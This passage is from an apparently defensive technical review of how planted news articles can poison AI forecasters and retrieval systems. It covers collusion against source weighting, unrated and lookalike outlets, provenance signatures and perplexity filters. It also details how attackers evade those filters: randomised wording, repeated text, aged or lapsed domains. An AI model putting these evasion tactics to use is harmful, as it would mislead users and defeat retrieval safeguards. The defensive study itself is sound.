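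Suppose three honest outlets, A, B and C, and a dishonest site, D, answer five test questions. A answers all five correctly, B gets only question 4 wrong, and C gets only question 5 wrong. D gives false answers to questions 1 to 3 and true answers to questions 4 and 5. The true answer wins every vote by three to one. D gets a reliability of 0.4 and a weight of 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6, and any one honest outlet can outvote it.

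Now suppose the attacker sets up three more sites that give the same answers as D. On questions 1 to 3, the false answers win by four votes to three, so the method treats them as correct. A now matches the provisional answers on only two questions, and B and C on one each, while the colluding sites match on all five.

| | Reliability / weight with one dishonest site | Reliability / weight with four colluding sites |
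|---|---|---|
| Outlet A | 1.0 / 3.0 | 0.4 / 1.8 |
| Outlet B | 0.8 / 2.2 | 0.2 / 0.4 |
| Outlet C | 0.8 / 2.2 | 0.2 / 0.4 |
| Each dishonest site | 0.4 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 6.0 |

Another round doesn't correct the mistake, because the false answers now win by 24 to 2.6. From then on, a single colluding site can outvote all three honest outlets on any question. The attacker needs even fewer sites if the honest outlets don't cover every question. Two colluding sites are enough if each of the first three questions is covered by only one honest outlet.

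A site can get a high weight without lying on any of the test questions. If D alone answers all five correctly, it gets a weight of 3.0, the same as A and more than B's 2.2. If B is then the only honest outlet to cover the question the attacker cares about, D's false report outweighs B's.

Hwang and colleagues got better results in their own tests. They simulated nine sources, each truthful either 90% or 10% of the time. An unweighted majority vote became much less accurate once more than four sources were unreliable, but the weighted method stayed accurate. A likely reason for the better results is that sources that err independently often give different wrong answers, while colluding sites all give the same one.

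Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on real people, using Google News to check their claims. It estimated one politician's reliability at 0.175, compared with 0.165 according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For an X account that posts breaking news, the estimate was 0.66 and the true figure was 0.74. The method judged about 94% of the politicians' claims correctly but only 80% of the account's posts, because few other outlets had covered the stories yet. Hwang and colleagues expect similar trouble with specialised topics, and they note that a reliable source can suddenly become unreliable if someone hacks its account.

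Human ratings could make the method harder to manipulate. Jia and colleagues suggest starting their system with a small set of verified authors, and the same idea works here. If unrated sites start with a weight of 0.2, the four colluding sites in the example have only 0.8 votes against the honest outlets' three, and the true answers win. The attacker would need 16 sites instead of four. Where possible, it would be better to detect that the sites belong together and count them as one.

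### Outlets without a rating

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, measured how often scores are available for the news outlets that AI search models cite. In about 24,000 conversations, twelve models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google cited 1,795 news domains. Lin and colleagues' list had scores for 71.5% of them. The scored domains received 80.8% of the news citations, so roughly one in five citations led to an outlet with no score.

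The gap is probably larger for planted articles. Yang identified news sites using existing lists, so a fake news site on none of them did not count as news. The models cited 83,533 domains, and only 9% of the citations went to recognised news outlets. A forecaster would presumably read more news than these users did, but it will also find company pages, blogs and sites created after the raters did their work.

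Ratings also go out of date. Some outlets on Lin and colleagues' list were no longer active, so Yang and Menczer kept only those that also appeared in a 2022 ranking of the 5.5 million most popular websites. This removed about a third of the list.

NewsGuard advertises ratings for more than 35,000 sources, which it says account for over 95% of engagement. Those ratings can still miss outlets with few readers, and a question about a provincial election may depend on one of them. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* mentions a team that looks for new sites spreading false claims, but the team has to find a site before the forecaster reads it.

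A deployer therefore needs a rule for unrated outlets. Excluding them turns the scores into an allowlist, and treating them like well-rated outlets turns the scores into a blocklist. Each option has the weaknesses of the list it creates. Giving unrated outlets a middle value fails if the attacker has several sites. Five unrated sites with a weight of 0.5 each have a total weight of 2.5, compared with 0.9 for one good newspaper.

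One remedy is to cap the combined weight of all unrated outlets. With a cap of 0.5, the five sites could no longer outweigh the newspaper, while a lone local report would still count when no rated outlet had covered the story. When the planted article is the only coverage, the cap doesn't help, and the forecaster should at least treat the report as unconfirmed.

How a screen treats unrated outlets may matter more than which cut-off score it uses. Yang found that AI search models rarely cited low-scoring outlets, so a cut-off would remove few of the articles these models normally use.

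### Political bias and good articles in bad outlets

The most common complaint about reputation scores is that they are politically biased. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative think tank, reports that right-of-center critics accuse NewsGuard of favouring traditional newspapers over conservative outlets, which NewsGuard denies. Media Bias Fact Check concedes that there is no universally accepted formula for measuring political bias and that its bias ratings involve human judgment. It rates more right-leaning than left-leaning outlets as having low credibility. Its *About This Data* attributes this to the sites that readers submit, the growth of partisan disinformation networks and anti-science positions, and maintains that Media Bias Fact Check applies the same method to all outlets.

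The six rating sets could agree because their raters share a political bias. An experiment by Pennycook and Rand, which Yang and Menczer describe, provides better evidence that expert ratings aren't mostly partisan. Members of the public rated news sources in line with their own politics, but the combined ratings of both sides correlated strongly with the experts' ratings.

Language models add their own political bias. Yang and Menczer compared the models' ratings with the experts' to cancel out any real difference in quality between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning American outlets more than the experts did. Telling a model to answer as a political independent reduced the bias and brought its ratings somewhat closer to the experts'.

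Biased reputation scores matter most to a forecaster on political questions, where filtering by them could remove one side's reporting. A partisan outlet may be the first to learn that its own side's candidate is about to withdraw. A filter that drops the outlet would miss this news, even if the outlet deserves its low score.

This is part of a wider problem with judging an article by its outlet. A poor outlet can publish an accurate football result, and respected outlets carried the fake Litecoin release. Reliability also varies by subject. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper Pravda on atomic submarines. A single score per outlet can't reflect that an individual can be a better source than a newspaper on a topic they know well.

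Judging sources by general impression is worse, though. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues had annotators rate the sources of conflicting web pages. The annotators rated as trustworthy about 70% of the misleading sources that Media Bias Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. They were especially likely to trust sources that looked like mainstream news.

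### Cut-off, weight or label

A deployer can use an outlet's score as a cut-off, a weight or a label. A cut-off removes every article from outlets that score below a set value. A weight changes how much an article counts, either when the system chooses which passages to read or when it adds up separate answers, as Hwang and colleagues do. A label puts the score next to the passage in the prompt and leaves the judgment to the model.

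Ge and colleagues compared all three on their CONFACT dataset of 611 claims that fact-checkers had already settled. Searches for these claims returned both supporting and opposing pages. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported this, while the BBC reported that Pogba called the story "total fake". The models had to decide whether each claim was true, with or without Media Bias Fact Check's information about the sources.

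| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Cut-off | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Weight | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Label | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

The cut-off made practically no difference, and the weight made all three models less accurate. The weight added a multiple of the credibility score to each passage's relevance score, so passages from good outlets that said little about the claim could displace more useful ones. Jia and colleagues avoid this by selecting the most relevant documents first and then ranking them by authority, an order that Ge and colleagues did not test.

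The labels helped only slightly, adding between 5 and 14 correct answers on the 611 claims. Since 79.5% of the claims were false, a program that always answered no would have scored higher than almost every result in the table. The labels also raised a score that weights true and false claims equally, from 66 to 68 for Llama and from 71 to 73 for Mistral. Asking Llama to reason before answering raised its accuracy by six percentage points without any ratings.

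Ge and colleagues also tried to cover outlets that Media Bias Fact Check hadn't rated, by having a language model search the web for information about each one and write a description. With these descriptions, the cut-off lowered Llama's accuracy to 67.1%, while the labels worked about as well as before. A mistaken description does more damage when it causes the cut-off to remove an article than when the model can weigh it against the article's text.

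Forecasting is harder than this test in that a forecaster may read a planted article before anyone has denied it. Most of the false claims in the test had been public long enough for somebody to refute them, and the search had found an opposing page for every claim.

The choice of cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. On Lin and colleagues' scale, Yang counts everything above 0.5 as high quality, while Keßler and colleagues call an outlet reliable only above 0.66. An outlet scoring 0.6 would therefore pass only Yang's test.

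### Whether models pay attention to the source

A label can help only if the model uses it. Lu and Zhang's experiment seems to show labels being ignored, since their planted articles had nearly the same effect under all three kinds of publisher name. But Schuster and colleagues found that the source influenced all 13 models they tested.

They gave each model two tables about an invented person, building or other entity. The tables differed in one fact, such as the person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. They then attributed the tables to different sources and measured how much the probability of each answer changed:

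preference for A's source = Pr(answer A with sources) − Pr(answer A without sources)

Each pair appeared in both orders, because models tend to favour a particular position. Overall, the models ranked government agencies highest, followed by newspapers and then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

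The disagreement probably comes from how the source reached the model rather than from the choice of models, since both studies used the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Schuster and colleagues put the source directly above each table. Lu and Zhang attached it to the article in the archive, but their published prompts for rating, summarising and forecasting have no field for the publisher. If the program used exactly these prompts, the forecasting model received only bullet points, which may not have named the publisher.

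The numbers fit this explanation. Rerunning Lu and Zhang's forecaster unchanged moved individual forecasts up or down by 0.06 on average. Over 500 questions, that would shift the average forecast by around 0.003, as much as the differences between the three labels. Their experiment shows that this pipeline ignores the publisher, but a forecaster given the source next to each bullet point might behave differently.

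The two studies also gave the models different tasks. Schuster and colleagues' models had to choose between two equally plausible facts using only the source as a guide. Lu and Zhang's forecaster read up to ten articles, and the genuine ones did not necessarily contradict the planted ones. A preference for better sources makes little difference when nothing contradicts a false report.

Repetition can override a model's preference for better sources. When Schuster and colleagues showed models one table from a government agency and two copies of the social media table, under different usernames, every model favoured the social media version. The average preference shifted towards it by 34 percentage points, and by 30 when both copies came from the same user, although a second copy from the same person adds no evidence. Listing two users above a single table shifted it by only 6 points, so the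 models were responding mainly to the repeated text and much less to the number of sources. An attacker without a reputable name could exploit this by publishing the same false claim several times.

The models' preferences may also let a fake news site gain some credibility just by having a newspaper-like name. Schuster and colleagues made up all their newspapers, combining typical names such as "Herald" with an invented town, and the models still preferred them to individuals as sources. A label with a looked-up rating gives the model better information than the name alone, provided that the program finds the rating through the verified domain and keeps the label attached when it condenses the article.

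Instructions to consider the credibility of sources and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases they did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they trained a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, to give the same answer with a repeated table as the original model gave without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider the sources, this training reduced the effect of repetition by almost 80%, and it worked for types of source that were not in the training data. However, the repeated tables were exact copies, and planted articles can make the same claim in different words.

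## Publication history and proof of origin

An outlet that nobody has rated still leaves dated records, including its domain registration, its certificate for encrypted connections and probably some pages saved by crawlers. A deployer can use these records to estimate how long the outlet has existed and to see what it published before the article in question. They are most useful against an attacker who hurriedly builds a site for one forecasting question. Digital signatures address the separate question of whether an article comes from the publisher named on it.

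### The age of a site

Anyone can look up a domain's registration record for free. For most domains, the record includes the registration date and the registrar, the company that sold the name. If the domain was registered last week, its current owner almost certainly has no track record at that address, even if the site has many articles with older dates.

An old registration date shows much less, because it belongs to the domain name, not its owner. A domain can sit empty for ten years, and its registration date usually stays the same when it is sold. It gets a new date only if it lapses completely before someone registers it again. A change in the owner's name would reveal a sale, but most records now omit the name for privacy. A new registrar or a move to different servers may point to a sale, though honest newspapers make these changes too. The registration date doesn't help with blogs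 hosted on a platform's domain, because even a new blog has the platform's date.

Certificate logs partly fill that gap. Organisations that issue website certificates record them in public logs, because major browsers would otherwise reject the certificates. The first entry for a hostname gives a date by which somebody was preparing a website there. Many entries name a single subdomain, although a platform can also cover all its subdomains with one certificate. The logs don't record what a site published, and certificates can be free, so an empty site can easily build up years of entries.

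Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keep dated copies of web pages. A deployer can use them to discover that a supposed local newspaper's website was selling shoes two years ago. The oldest copy proves that the site existed by that date. If an archive has no copies of a site, its crawlers may never have visited it.

It is unclear how well these checks separate planted articles from genuine ones in forecasting. Lu and Zhang tested three defences, none of which used domain age, so their results give no detection or false positive rate for an age limit. A deployer who wanted to reject domains younger than, say, 90 days would have to measure both rates first.

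### What the outlet and the author published before

The news archive that Lu and Zhang used also serves as a publication history. For *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) processed all of Common Crawl News from August 2016 to April 2026 into a searchable collection of 1.36 billion articles from about 103,000 registered domains. Searching it for a phrase takes a few milliseconds. A program could use it to check when a domain first appeared, how much it has published and on which subjects. These records would reveal unusual changes, such as a gardening site suddenly reporting on a central bank.

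The crawler finds articles through feeds and site maps, so the archive favours outlets that maintain them. The monthly total peaked at 18.1 million articles in November 2022 and dropped in 2023. Lazzaroni and colleagues suggest this may be because publishers began to block the crawler. A respected newspaper that blocks it can appear to have stopped publishing, while an attacker has good reason to allow it.

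Small outlets are also harder to trace to a country. Lazzaroni and colleagues combined five kinds of evidence to assign each domain to a country, but failed for 41.9% of domains. These unassigned domains published 16.6% of the articles, or about 5,200 each, compared with 18,900 for domains with a known country. Most of the unassigned domains lack both a country ending, such as .fr, and an entry in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia.

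Author histories are weaker evidence. A quarter of the articles have no byline, and the rest contain 14.9 million different author names, counting variant spellings separately. A name's familiarity proves little, because an unfamiliar name may belong to a new reporter and an attacker can put a real journalist's name on a planted article.

### Printed dates and crawl dates

Publishers supply the dates on their articles, and these dates can be wrong. Lu and Zhang's archive covers crawls from June 2024 to September 2025, but its articles carry dates from 1995 to 2029. They therefore used crawl time instead, and when they checked 10,000 retrieved articles, none came from after the forecast date.

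A crawl date proves that a page existed by then if the crawler kept a copy. If an article's stated date is later than its first crawl by more than a time-zone difference, the stated date is wrong. If an article is dated 2019 but was first crawled in 2025, the date may be false or the crawler may have found the page late. Crawl time alone can also make old news look recent, so a story from years earlier could pass even Lu and Zhang's 60-day window if the crawler had only just reached it. A program that compares the two dates can at least flag such cases.

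Search engines' date filters do not reliably exclude information from after the chosen date. Researchers often use these filters to test forecasters on past questions, because they are meant to hide everything that appeared after a question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked this for about 390 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. They fetched roughly 100 pages per question and had a language model grade any later information in them. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with major later information, and 41% had a page that gave away the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. The model gave the same grade as human annotators on 76% of a sample, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

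Later information got in by four routes:

- **Updated pages.** A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Links to other stories.** A 2016 article about North Korean missiles had a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** One page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of US-Iran conflict up to 2025 contained no war, which more or less answered whether there would be one by 2024.

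The ranking of search results can leak information even when every date is correct. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7" restricted to pages from before 2022. The top results included articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel-Hamas conflict only in 2023.

El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. Its Brier score was 0.108 when it read the pages with major leaks and 0.242 when it read only pages with no later information. The gap would be smaller for the average question, because they chose questions whose answers had leaked, but it is still large enough to spoil a test of a filter. A leaked outcome can contradict a planted article and correct the forecast, which would make the filter look more effective than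 it is. Such tests need a frozen archive like Lu and Zhang's.

A live forecaster can't read about an outcome that hasn't happened yet, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness, because text on a page may be newer than the date the filter uses. If a deployer admitted only pages that the search engine dated as more than a month old, a false sentence added today to a page from 2017 could pass. Comparing the page with an archived copy would expose the addition.

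### How signed articles work

A publisher signs an article digitally with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, an attacker can't produce a valid signature for a different text. In a signed feed, the publisher signs the articles it sends out, and the deployer checks them with a public key obtained from the publisher beforehand.

A signature is most useful when a forecaster gets an article through an aggregator or archive, since a forecaster that fetches pages directly can already check the hostname.

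Signed feeds require an arrangement with each publisher. Content Credentials are an attempt at a common standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes the BBC, Google and OpenAI. A credential is a signed record attached to a piece of content, with details such as who made it, when and with what tools. Following C2PA's specification, a program checks it roughly like this:

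1. It finds the credential in the page or in a separate file.
2. It computes a hash of the content, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and compares it with the hash in the credential.
3. It checks the signature with the signer's public key.
4. It confirms that the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's trust list and was valid at the time of signing. A trusted time-stamp makes this possible years later.

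These steps identify the software or camera that signed the content, but a forecaster also needs to know who published it. IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), from the news industry's technical standards body, explains that a publisher adds its identity with a second certificate. The program also has to check that certificate against IPTC's list of news publishers.

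C2PA began with media files and added plain text in December 2025. The plain-text method writes the whole credential into the text, encoding each byte as one of 256 invisible characters, so the credential can survive copying and pasting. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, object that this breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that defines the characters. According to the documentation of the software library *c2pa_unstructured_text*, C2PA recommends the method only where nothing else is feasible. C2PA has a separate method for web pages.

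A forecaster could easily destroy the credential before checking it. Most pipelines strip a web page down to the article text, which would probably remove a credential stored in the page's code. A summary of the article also does not match the hash. The program therefore has to check the original page and keep the result with the article.

### Few publishers sign their news

According to IPTC, France Télévisions was the first news provider to routinely sign its daily news output, but it signs video broadcasts. IPTC's *Origin Verified News Publishers List* also names the BBC, Canada's CBC, the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle, and the news agency AFP. IPTC reports that at a conference in Tokyo in October 2026, Ukraine's public broadcaster explained why it signs its journalism, and a Japanese broadcaster revealed that it had been using the system for a year.

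These are exceptions. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) examines photographs on news sites every month. In November it found credentials on 0.54% of 7,350 photographs from 477 publishers, or about 40 pictures. The share is probably even lower for written articles, because C2PA added support for text only recently.

Even those few credentials may not come from the publisher. In July, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) found 15 credentials among 6,845 images. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two, and no news publisher had signed any. A program that trusted every valid credential would have preferred pictures from an AI company to ordinary press photographs. Two of the 15 failed the check, but neither failure need involve deception. One certificate had expired, and the other image had changed after signing, which often happens when a delivery network compresses a picture.

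A publisher's certificate costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year, and IPTC expects most of the expense to come from connecting the signing software to the newsroom's systems. IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be a warning sign. A forecaster that rejected articles without credentials now would lose nearly all genuine news.

### A valid signature on a false story

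According to C2PA (2025), credentials show whether the information about a file's origin is well formed and free from tampering, not whether it is true. They also don't show whether the article itself is true. IPTC verifies that applicants for its list are news publishers but doesn't judge the quality of their journalism.

An attacker with a registered company could therefore sign planted articles in the company's name, whether or not IPTC accepted the company. If GlobeNewswire had signed its releases in 2021, the false one about Walmart and Litecoin would presumably have had a valid signature too, because it went out through GlobeNewswire's own system. Signatures also can't protect against an insider who changes a page before the organisation signs it. But they can stop an outsider from passing off an article as the BBC's if the BBC signs all its articles and the forecaster knows to expect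 a signature.

### The price of looking established

Registering an ordinary domain typically costs between ten and twenty dollars a year, so the main obstacle to having an old one is the wait. The attacker has to prepare before the question becomes urgent, which is easy for an election with a fixed date and harder for a sudden bankruptcy. A site with a general news name could be used for either.

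*Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) gives an example of such preparation. The Bloomberg investigation draws on 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company sanctioned by the US, UK and EU for Kremlin-directed disinformation. The agency planned a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks, partly to influence search engines and AI chatbots. One proposal, dated 14 April 2026, before Armenia's vote on 7 June, was for an Armenian reference site that would accuse a leading politician of invented crimes.

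Baker and Bengani found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia registered in January. By election day the sites were more than four months old, so they would have passed a 90-day age limit. Their hosting provider suspended them on 9 June, two days after the vote. The evidence that the agency ran them is circumstantial. The agency had planned to use hosting in Turkey, and the host of one site had an office there. Websites run by a group that works with the agency also credited images to that site. But the three sites were older than the proposal, so they may have belonged to an earlier project or to someone else.

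The three sites had pages copied from Wikipedia, which gives a new site a large archive at once. A planning document for a similar German project mentions 200,000 pages, a figure the agency had reason to inflate. A filter that only counted earlier pages would favour such a site over a small local paper.

Running an outlet honestly for a while is more convincing and takes more work. A website in the leaked files, the "World Center for Strategic Studies", rewrites articles from established journals to suit the Kremlin. One piece summarises a paper presented at a French research institute but adds a conclusion that isn't in the paper. A program that checked only the site's subjects and output would classify it as an ordinary think tank. Professional versions can be expensive, and 404 Media reports a $900,000 invoice for a think-tank project meant to influence AI search results on Israel's behalf.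 That sum included audience research and scriptwriting, and an attacker placing one false story would need far less money.

Buying a lapsed domain avoids the wait for a new site to build up a history, because the buyer takes over the previous owner's archived pages and incoming links, and possibly a good reputation score or a place on an allowlist. Prices range from little more than the registration fee to many thousands of dollars for a well-known name. The history often has a visible break, such as a year without archived pages followed by a new subject or language. A deployer should therefore check for continuity, not just the earliest date.

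Lookalike domains need no history of their own, because they imitate the name of an existing outlet. In a campaign researchers call Doppelganger, a network of websites impersonated news outlets across Europe to spread false stories about Ukraine. According to FinChannel, the United States says the Social Design Agency led the campaign. Matching domains exactly against an allowlist rejects a lookalike, and checking its registration date usually flags it. The danger is greater when a model is given only the outlet's name or judges the address by its appearance. A lookalike can't copy the real outlet's signature, but this rarely helps while most genuine articles are also unsigned.

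Old network records can expose some of these sites. The leaked files included pictures of the software the agency used to manage 42 websites. Baker and Bengani used historical IP address records to confirm that all 42 had existed, almost all at the same Russian address. An attacker can change where a site points today but can't easily remove old entries from other people's databases. However, the investigators had the leaked pictures to start from, and a shared address is weak evidence by itself because hosting companies often put unrelated customers on one server.

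### Genuine sources that look new

Every check on age also flags genuine news. A start-up covering a neglected town has a recently registered domain, as does the official website of a new political party or public inquiry. A new page on an old government domain passes a check on domain age but fails a check for archived copies. The first report of a new event is also recent, and forecasters search in order to find recent news.

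An age limit is safer for domains than for individual articles. But the program should treat a domain with no recorded history as being of unknown age, because the record could be empty either because a crawler was blocked or because the outlet was newly invented. A deployer could have the program hold back reports from young domains until an older, independent outlet confirms them. This gives the target of a hoax time to deny it, but it also delays genuine news, and some local stories never get a second report.

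## Perplexity filters

When a site has no useful history, an article's wording may still show that it was planted. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Text that a program has assembled piece by piece to fool a search system tends to score very high, while text that a language model has written in its ordinary style tends to score low. A filter can therefore flag articles with very high or low scores, but attackers can keep their articles between these extremes, and some genuine news also scores very high or low.

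### How the score works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability. To score an article, a program takes the probability of each token that actually came next and combines them:

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(token given the preceding tokens))

where t is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms add up to −4.16, so the average is −1.04 and the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.83. The model was about as unsure, on average, as if it had been choosing between 2.83 equally likely tokens.

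One rare token raises the perplexity of a short text much more than that of a long one. If the example had a fifth token with a probability of 0.001, such as an unfamiliar surname, its perplexity would rise from 2.83 to 9.1. Adding the same surname to a text of 100 equally predictable tokens would raise the perplexity only from 2.83 to about 3.0. Scores are therefore much noisier for short news items than for long articles.

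Perplexity scores also depend on the model that computes them. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 46.6 for genuine passages from FiQA, a collection of financial texts, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports 20.1 using Llama 2. The two studies sampled different passages, which may explain part of the gap, but a deployer can't copy a cut-off from a paper that used another model.

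### Setting the cut-off

To set a cut-off, the deployer scores a sample of genuine articles and decides what share of them the filter may wrongly remove. With 1,000 articles and a false positive rate of 5%, a low cut-off goes just above the 50th lowest score, and the filter removes everything below it. A high cut-off goes just below the 50th highest score. A filter that uses both cut-offs might allow 2.5% at each end.

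This procedure needs no examples of planted articles, which helps because the deployer rarely knows what they will look like. But the false positive rate holds only for articles that resemble the sample. A cut-off based on national newspapers could remove far more than 5% of local or translated news. If the sample includes a lot of machine-written text, the low cut-off will be too low and let more planted articles through.

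The program has to score the original articles before the forecaster condenses them into bullet points. A language model writes the bullet points, so they would probably look predictable even if a person wrote the article.

### High cut-offs and fluent attacks

The high cut-off is the older method. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, tested it on "blocker" documents, which stop a question-answering system from answering a particular question. Their program built each document by swapping individual tokens and keeping the changes that moved the system's response towards a refusal, without requiring the text to read naturally. About 680 blockers had an average perplexity of 290.64 under Llama 2, compared with 15.93 for 250 clean documents.

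The AUC (area under the curve) is the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen attack document scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. The blockers' AUC was 0.95, although the paper prints it as 0.05, apparently because the comparison ran in the opposite direction.

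Shafran and colleagues expected attackers to get past the filter by also optimising for natural wording, and later attacks have done so. In *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a language model revises a whole document until it ranks well in searches and argues persuasively for a false claim. The attacker doesn't need access to the target system or its users' questions. On biomedical texts, the median log perplexity was about 1.0 for both MIRAGE documents and genuine ones, compared with about 5.0 for GCG, an attack that optimises individual tokens. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are roughly 2.7 and 148.

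A high cut-off would easily catch the GCG documents, but it would have made no difference in this test, because none of them reached the top five search results in 1,000 trials. The fluent documents did so in 76% of trials, and when they did, they led GPT-4o mini to repeat the false claim in 78% of its answers. The filter still has some use, since another token-by-token attack reached the top five in 66% of trials. But planting news doesn't require such methods, because Lu and Zhang's retriever found most of their articles without any tuning.

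Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues tested documents containing made-up disagreements between sources, which are meant to make the system give a vague answer. A language model writes and refines these documents too. The table uses Llama 2 perplexity scores to compare them with genuine passages from three standard question sets.

| Question set | Genuine passages, mean | Attack documents, mean | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
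| Natural Questions (general facts) | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA (financial advice) | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

On Natural Questions, the filter was barely better than chance. The mean perplexity of the genuine passages is misleading because a few of them scored extremely high, giving a standard deviation of 101. The attack documents had a standard deviation of only 2.1, and their scores fell among those of ordinary genuine passages, so neither a high nor a low cut-off could isolate them.

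On HotpotQA, the attack documents usually had higher perplexity than the genuine ones, but the means were almost equal, presumably because a few very high scores again pulled up the genuine mean. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues report that any cut-off strict enough to catch the attack would also flag many genuine passages.

The result for FiQA was the opposite. An AUC of 0.197 means that the attack document was the more predictable one in about 80% of comparisons, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text missed the attack entirely. Removing low-perplexity text would work better, but Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues warn that this would also remove the most reliable genuine passages. Their warning is plausible, but they didn't measure the effect. A deployer who doesn't know the attack also can't tell in advance whether to remove high- or low-perplexity text.

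An attacker can also lower a text's perplexity without improving the writing, by repeating it. Chang and colleagues studied hidden instructions rather than false news, and their attack texts had an average perplexity of 154.1 under GPT-2. Repeating the malicious text once lowered this to 14.4, well below the average of 46.6 for genuine texts. A model predicts the second copy almost perfectly after reading the first, which roughly halves the logarithm of the perplexity. The new perplexity should therefore be close to the square root of the old one, which is about 12.4 here. Flagging texts with unusually low perplexity, or running a simple search for repeated passages, might catch this trick.

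### Low cut-offs and ordinary model prose

Rejecting text with low perplexity works better against planted news. A language model mostly chooses tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its articles have low perplexity when the same model scores them. Genuine reporting contains more unexpected names, figures and turns of phrase.

Lu and Zhang measured a median perplexity of 2.9 for their planted articles and 8.9 for genuine news. When they set the cut-off to reject 5% of the genuine articles, the filter removed every planted article, and the attack no longer had any noticeable effect on the forecasts.

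This was the easiest case for the filter, because the scoring model had also written the articles. A deployer will rarely know which model an attacker uses. When Lu and Zhang scored the articles with a different model, the filter still removed 92%. However, one model with 7 billion parameters wrote all the articles, so the result may not hold for articles by much larger models.

The result didn't hold against an adaptive attacker, who knows which filter is in use and changes the articles to pass it. Lu and Zhang had the model choose its words more randomly, which raised the median to 5.8 and lowered the detection rate to 31%. The articles were as persuasive as before, reversing 75% of the eligible forecasts without the filter and 67% with it. The average shift towards the attacker's side fell only from 0.211 to 0.174.

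This small improvement is to be expected, because removing 31% of five articles leaves about three and a half, and three were enough to reverse 70% of the forecasts without a filter. The filter should help more against an attacker who publishes only one article. If a single article written with more randomness reversed 56% of forecasts, as an ordinary one did, and the filter caught it 31% of the time, the reversal rate would be about 42%, including forecasts that reverse just from being rerun.

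Raising the cut-off to 5.8 would catch half of the more random articles. It would also wrongly flag between 5% and 50% of genuine news, since the original cut-off was lower and half of the genuine articles scored below 8.9. Lu and Zhang expect that heavier paraphrasing, or mixing in genuine sentences, would narrow the gap further, but they left this for later work.

Their comparison of defences also gives no Brier score for the perplexity filter without an attack, though it gives one for the allowlist and for a method that makes a separate forecast from each article. A false positive rate of 5% doesn't show whether the wrongly removed articles mattered to the forecasts.

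### Scoring the two halves separately

A single score for a whole article can hide an odd passage. Suppose the first half of a text has a perplexity of 40 and the second half 8. If the halves are equally long, the whole text scores about 18, which may look ordinary. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, try to catch such texts by scoring the halves separately. Their system, RAGuard, works as follows:

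1. It retrieves three times as many texts as it needs, usually 15 instead of five, to have enough left after filtering.
2. It splits each text into two parts and calculates the logarithm of each part's perplexity.
3. It subtracts the second logarithm from the first and flags the text if the difference is unusually large in either direction.
4. It takes the larger of the two logarithms and flags the text if that value is unusually high.
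5. It flags any text whose meaning is unusually close to the question, because attackers often tailor texts to the question so that the search will find them.
6. It removes every flagged text and passes on the five most relevant of the rest.

The cut-offs come from 1,000 texts sampled at random from the collection. Step 3 cuts the top and bottom 2.5%, while steps 4 and 5 each cut only the top 2.5%. In the example above, the logarithms are 3.69 and 2.08, a difference of 1.61. The system would flag the text if fewer than 2.5% of the sampled texts had a difference that large.

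Cheng and colleagues tested the system on 100 questions from each collection, with five planted texts per question. In the main experiment, they used an established attack called PoisonedRAG and assumed that the attacker knew how the retriever worked. The table gives the detection rates for different combinations of tests. MS-MARCO is a set of web-search questions.

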